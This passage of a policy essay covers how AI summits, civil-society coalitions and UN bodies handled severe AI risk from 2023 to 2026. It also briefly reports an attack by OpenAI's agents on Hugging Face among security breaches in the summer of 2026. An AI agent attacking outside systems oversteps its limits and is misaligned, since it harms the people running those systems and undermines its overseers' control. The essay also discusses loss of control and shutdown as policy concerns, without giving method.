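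In a July 2025 commentary, Brookings welcomed the move away from existential risk, arguing that time and money were short and other harms were more urgent. It relied on the claim that there was "not a shred of evidence" of AI agents coming close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician. That is no longer true, as the leading companies now use AI for a growing share of their research. A government that accepted Brookings' reasoning then would have grounds to focus on severe risk again today.

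The Delhi declaration had the most signatories, but it disappointed people who work on human rights because it referred to "social good" without including any rights standards or means of accountability. Anzabi cites a keyword analysis of the programme in which "innovation", "growth" and "productivity" appeared throughout, while "human rights" and "surveillance" hardly appeared in the titles of the main sessions.

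### The letter about Bletchley

Two days before the Bletchley summit opened, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners wrote to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling the summit "a missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress (TUC), Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter. The signatories included the AFL-CIO, the International Trade Union Confederation, Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute.

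The letter, which the TUC published in full, objected to a "closed door event" where participants speculated about remote existential risks from systems built by the companies that now wanted to shape the rules. It cited harms people already faced, such as dismissal by an algorithm, a loan decision based on a postcode, and biometric surveillance. The signatories wanted the communities most exposed to these harms to take part as equals.

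Their exclusion was only partial. The AI Now Institute, which had signed the letter, was invited to the summit and joined other civil-society guests there in a statement calling for regulation of harms that were already well established (AI Now Institute, *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*). *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reports that the letter's organisers also arranged to speak at a separate forum in London the day before the summit. But governments did not need union representatives in the room to agree the declaration.

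The letter briefly argues for starting with present harms, saying that dealing with them successfully "will lay the foundations for managing future risks". It does not explain how. A right to challenge an algorithm that sacks people would not help anyone find out whether a model could escape its developer's control. But a regulator with staff who can inspect such algorithms would be better prepared to inspect frontier models too.

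Amnesty International's *Artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023) was blunter, and urged the summit not to be led by "speculative discourses" on existential threats. Much of civil society was asking governments to talk less about extinction in 2023, and governments did talk less about it at the Paris summit fifteen months later.

### Whether breadth pushed severe risk out

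The timing fits the dilution objection. As the summits took on more subjects and more signatories, their promises about severe risk got weaker. France gave the Paris summit five themes, so officials had to divide their time between the thresholds from Seoul and jobs, culture and public-interest AI. A text that 58 states can sign is also likely to be vaguer than one that 27 can sign.

Four summits are a small sample, however, and anything else that changed steadily between 2023 and 2026 would fit the pattern equally well.

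The Seoul and Delhi summits fit poorly with the objection that broad coalitions dilute the focus on existential risk. Innovation and inclusivity were added to the Seoul summit's title, and leaders promised to "actively include" a wide range of voices, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reports. The summit still produced firmer language on severe risk than Bletchley had. In Delhi, catastrophic risk lost ground to growth and productivity, but so did rights and fairness, whose advocates should have been gaining ground if their concerns had crowded out catastrophic risk.

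The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, is a useful comparison because its membership did not grow. TV BUS's *¡El G7 no debe acelerar sino asegurar la IA!*, an opinion article, recounts that the G7 adopted a code of conduct for safe AI in 2023. Two years later, its leaders discussed trust mainly as a way to reassure customers while AI spread. By 2026, its digital ministers wanted to speed up adoption and addressed AI's dangers mostly by protecting children and the environment. A small, fairly like-minded group therefore moved in the same direction as the summits. Breadth may still be partly responsible, since children and the environment are the sort of popular subjects that the objection warns about.

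Changes of government explain some of what happened. Joe Biden's administration had signed the texts at Bletchley and Seoul, but President Trump took office three weeks before Paris, and his vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Trump's victory can't explain the agenda, though, because France chose its five themes in 2024, before the American election. Britain had also changed government since Bletchley, and its new government complained that the Paris text did too little about national security. By its own account, then, Britain refused to sign because the text was too weak on serious dangers, whereas Vance disliked any emphasis on danger.

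Competition between states explains more. President Macron used the Paris summit to advertise €109 billion of planned investment in French AI. When company heads proposed a slowdown in September 2026, Trump called it a sick conspiracy and wrote that only China was happy about it, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *ONU pede "ação urgente" para conter IA por riscos sem precedentes* (2026). A week later 22 leaders called for international oversight of frontier models. *22 nations, incluant plusieurs pays européens, soutiennent l'appel visant à maintenir l'IA* (2026) lists the United States, China and all four summit host countries among those that did not join.

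Most of the leaders who did sign, such as those of Norway, Kenya and Kazakhstan, govern countries without a leading AI developer, so they had less to lose from restraint. The pattern isn't perfect, since the United Arab Emirates signed despite its large ambitions in AI, and France convened a Security Council session on the subject that same week without signing.

Industry pressure is the hardest explanation to assess. Companies were well represented at Bletchley, and their presence alone did not keep severe risk off the agenda, since the summit concentrated on it. Companies also disagree with each other and with their own staff. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that employees, including senior executives, asked the American government in July 2026 to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. A company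 may still privately lobby against a particular clause while publicly asking for safeguards.

The best evidence for distinguishing these explanations would be successive drafts of the Paris and Delhi declarations, with a record of who asked for each change. If negotiators cut a paragraph on thresholds to make room for one on jobs, that would be evidence of dilution. If they cut it because they feared a rival might get ahead, competition would be the better explanation. A delegation's reversal after an election would suggest that the change of government mattered, and wording copied from a company's submission would suggest industry influence. Without such records, it would help to check whether severe risk also lost attention in countries that added no new subjects to their AI policy.

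In September 2026, severe risk returned to the top of the agenda at the United Nations, which has the widest membership of any forum and deals with every subject. El Cronista's *UN: AI experts demand independent inspections* links this to the summer's security breaches, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei told the Security Council that no state or company could manage the risks alone. This suggests that a forum's breadth doesn't stop governments from discussing severe risk once something has frightened them. But it may have kept them from doing a year or two of work on thresholds that would have been useful by then.

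### Why include poorer countries

Supporters of global inclusion argue first that it is fair, because people in poorer countries already suffer some of AI's worst harms. In January 2023 TIME reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour to read and label descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture, so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. Several said the work had scarred them. Most of the people who use the filter live elsewhere, as do most of the officials who decide what counts as safe AI.

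Few poorer countries have had much say. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. Only three African countries, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, signed the Bletchley declaration.

Critics add that talk of safety has mainly built institutions in rich countries. Britain came out of the Bletchley summit with a safety institute and the leadership of a scientific report, while Nairobi's data workers got nothing. The groups that campaign on severe risk are also concentrated in a few cities, such as San Francisco, London and Paris. Kenyans would die in a human extinction like everyone else, but a government that has seen no benefit from earlier safety agreements has little reason to put scarce diplomatic effort into the next one.

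CADE, a project that supports civil-society groups in digital policy, summarises one statement that calls for applying the climate-negotiation principle of common but differentiated responsibilities to AI. Under this principle, every country accepts some duty and rich countries accept more. The statement proposes global funding for AI infrastructure that people in the Global South would run. Such funding could make poorer countries more willing to join an agreement, but it would also spread computing power to more places that inspectors would have to monitor.

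The number of countries an agreement needs is open to dispute. Nearly all frontier developers are in the United States and China, so a deal between those two would cover most frontier development. California State Senator Jerry McNerney argued at a conference during the General Assembly that even one strict jurisdiction can have global effects, because training is so expensive that companies will build a single model to the strictest standard. This argument works for rules about how a model behaves but less well for a halt to training. A developer facing a halt in two countries could move to a third, much as data-centre builders move between American states, so a halt would be harder to evade if more countries signed.

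The Pro-Human AI Coalition is trying to organise countries other than the two leaders for similar reasons. The Elders, a group of former statesmen and women that Nelson Mandela founded, go further. Their *Governments must act now* describes the question of whom AI benefits and harms as "a shared global challenge, not a race between a handful of countries or companies". They mention catastrophic biological, chemical and nuclear risks alongside surveillance and the water that data centres use in drought-stricken regions.

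Affected people can sometimes change the rules themselves. Former Facebook moderators in Nairobi, who had spent their days viewing violent and sexual material for an outsourcing company, sued both Meta and their direct employer. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that the cases could go ahead. The ruling awarded no compensation, but technology companies can no longer count on avoiding Kenyan courts by hiring through a contractor.

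Workers have a more formal role at the International Labour Organization (ILO), where their delegates vote alongside governments and employers. In 2026 the ILO adopted protections for platform workers such as delivery riders, which the Business and Human Rights Centre describes as a landmark. ILO conventions bind only the countries that ratify them, so the effect will depend on national campaigns.

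Neither change bears directly on loss of control. The Kenyan ruling comes closest, because it makes developers answerable where harm occurs. But the moderators could sue because they had survived and could prove what had happened to them. Nobody could sue after human extinction, so the value of lawsuits against severe risk lies in making companies more careful beforehand.

### Red lines

By 2025 some rights organisations had begun to campaign on severe risk too. On 22 September that year the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations General Assembly. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 to ban certain AI behaviours and uses, with strong enforcement.

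The Global Call for AI Red Lines cites dangers that include engineered pandemics, mass unemployment, the manipulation of children and human rights violations. It also cites experts' warning that meaningful human control of AI will become increasingly hard to maintain in the coming years. According to Fast Company South Africa's *Global leaders call for urgent AI regulations* (2025), the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley coordinated the call.

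More than 200 people and 70 organisations signed at the launch, including Yoshua Bengio, former Irish president Mary Robinson, former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos, and senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* notes that many of the organisations are specifically dedicated to AI safety, so their signatures are not evidence that concern about catastrophe has spread beyond its original circle.

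The campaign asked for a narrow set of prohibitions. Fast Company South Africa's *The time for AI self regulation is over* (2025) stresses that the campaign did not want "a blanket moratorium". The campaign left the choice of red lines to governments and offered only examples. Those listed by CoinGeek include giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, letting weapons kill without meaningful human control, using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, and releasing uncontrolled agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

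This openness made the call easier to sign, just as the extinction statement was easier to sign because it proposed no remedy. It also left room for policy substitution. A treaty against social scoring would satisfy the call and protect many people from their own governments, but developers could keep racing under it. A ban on releasing agents that nobody can control would affect the race more, because developers would have to prove they could control an agent before releasing it. In September 2026, about three months before the deadline, the 22 leaders who wanted oversight of frontier models were still only proposing that governments develop common standards.

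### The call for a moratorium

On 29 September 2026, a year after the red lines campaign, a different group demanded an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI, a blanket measure that the earlier campaign had avoided. The group consists of more than 60 civil society organisations and experts (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Its members work on digital rights, labour, gender and racial justice, education, the environment and civil liberties. They include members of IFEX, an international network for freedom of expression. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces the statement.

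The signatories argue that voluntary commitments have failed because companies return to full speed after each warning. They point out that leading developers now admit the need to slow down. They mention experts' fear of an existential threat and, in the next sentence, list fraud, surveillance, weapons, misinformation, lost entry-level jobs and concentrated wealth. They treat all of these as reasons for the same measure, which the letter about Bletchley did not do.

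Their demands fall on three groups. Governments should halt the development, financing and sale of frontier models and begin to negotiate a binding treaty. Companies should stop developing, deploying and selling them. Investors should pause funding and disclose how much they already have at stake. The moratorium would last until five conditions were met:

- independent certification of models before release, including proof that people can contain them and shut them down
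- disclosure of companies' spending on safety, serious incidents and failed tests
- a duty to prevent harm to human rights and the environment, with civil and criminal liability for executives
- a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including runaway self-improvement
- strict controls on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance

In the two-developer game, this is a very large penalty for racing, imposed on both developers at once. It would reduce severe risk far more than most of what PauseAI's partners or the opponents of data centres have asked for. Organisations with broad aims therefore don't always choose the mild measure.

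The breadth is in the conditions instead. Certification, shutdown and the ban on uncontrollable systems directly concern severe risk, but environmental duties and rules for hospitals mostly don't. A government that wanted to resume development might satisfy the easier conditions and claim that the rest were nearly done. Another government, willing to halt frontier training for safety, might refuse to sign because it rejected criminal liability for environmental damage. The definition is also loose. It covers advanced or autonomous models with "the potential to cause severe or widespread harm", which could include many already on sale.

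Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian organisation that defends press freedom, backed the call for red lines in *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check ‘Unprecedented Dangers’* (2025) and the call for a moratorium twelve months later. It is an example of an organisation outside the rich countries, with no roots in AI safety, that moved towards the stronger demand as the danger became more visible. In the same week that it backed the moratorium, the Business and Human Rights Centre published an opinion article called *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*, using language that human-rights organisations had rarely used in 2023.

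Other groups have kept to their own subjects. On 2 October, three days after the moratorium call, 80 organisations and experts endorsed APC's *MAP-AI Open Letter*, which asks governments to put human rights at the centre of AI governance. So only part of civil society has taken up severe risk.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The United Nations has given civil society a more regular place than the summits did. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, member states agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly settled the details in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, and it summarises the evidence without telling governments which policies to adopt. Governments and others discuss what to do at the dialogue.

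Civil-society groups tried to influence both bodies from the start. In April 2025 they responded to an early draft that split the panel into an advisory committee and an expert committee. ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025) objected that the committees' roles were unclear. It also asked for safeguards against control by companies or states, continuing disclosure of members' interests, and real participation by affected communities and the countries of the global majority. The final design has a single panel, but governments had their own reasons to simplify it, so the letter may not have caused the change.

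ARTICLE 19's *Informal Stakeholder Consultation On the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) records that the organisation, which defends freedom of expression, also spoke at an official consultation in March 2026. Others sent written submissions. The United Nations proposed a format for the meeting in which a member state and a stakeholder from outside government would co-chair each thematic discussion, and members of the scientific panel could open it with a short talk. The signatories of the letter to Sunak had wanted something like this at Bletchley.

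The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its themes included safe and trustworthy AI, human rights, transparency and human oversight. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* quotes the secretary-general, António Guterres, telling participants that "machines can inform, but humans must decide, and answer". He also asked for data centres to run on renewable power by 2030.

Most of the civil-society groups there spoke about present harms. More than 50 organisations and experts, including Amnesty International, brought ten proposals to make AI safe for children, according to Save the Children's *Global coalition tells governments*. WITNESS, which helps people document abuses on video, warned that synthetic images are destroying trust in real evidence, according to its *At the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Afterwards, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society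 Read Out Report* asked states to include women and Indigenous peoples throughout the design and use of AI, and to protect communities' rights over their data. Campaigners who fear loss of control could have used the same sessions, and have reason to attend the next dialogue in 2027.

Within ten weeks the emphasis had changed. The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* reports that on 14 September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, wrote to governments and AI developers about "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives". The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI* quotes the same statement, in which he also called discrimination and surveillance "front and centre". He wanted companies to monitor their models' behaviour automatically and share what they learned from safety incidents, which would help with both present harms and existential risks.

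The 22 leaders who called for oversight a week later asked for mandatory tests before release, independent evaluators with enough access to judge a model, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, verify compliance and call governments together when a model crosses a defined level of capability. Using a capability level as a trigger revives the thresholds from the Seoul summit. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement is not binding and doesn't define the thresholds.

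Guterres supports the idea, but neither the panel nor the dialogue can impose it. Governments would have to negotiate a treaty, and the two with the most advanced developers, the United States and China, have rejected a slowdown. Civil-society groups can speak, submit evidence and help chair discussions at the dialogue, but they have no vote on what governments sign. Their influence over Washington and Beijing will depend mostly on what they can do inside each country, and independent groups have far less room to campaign in China than in the United States.
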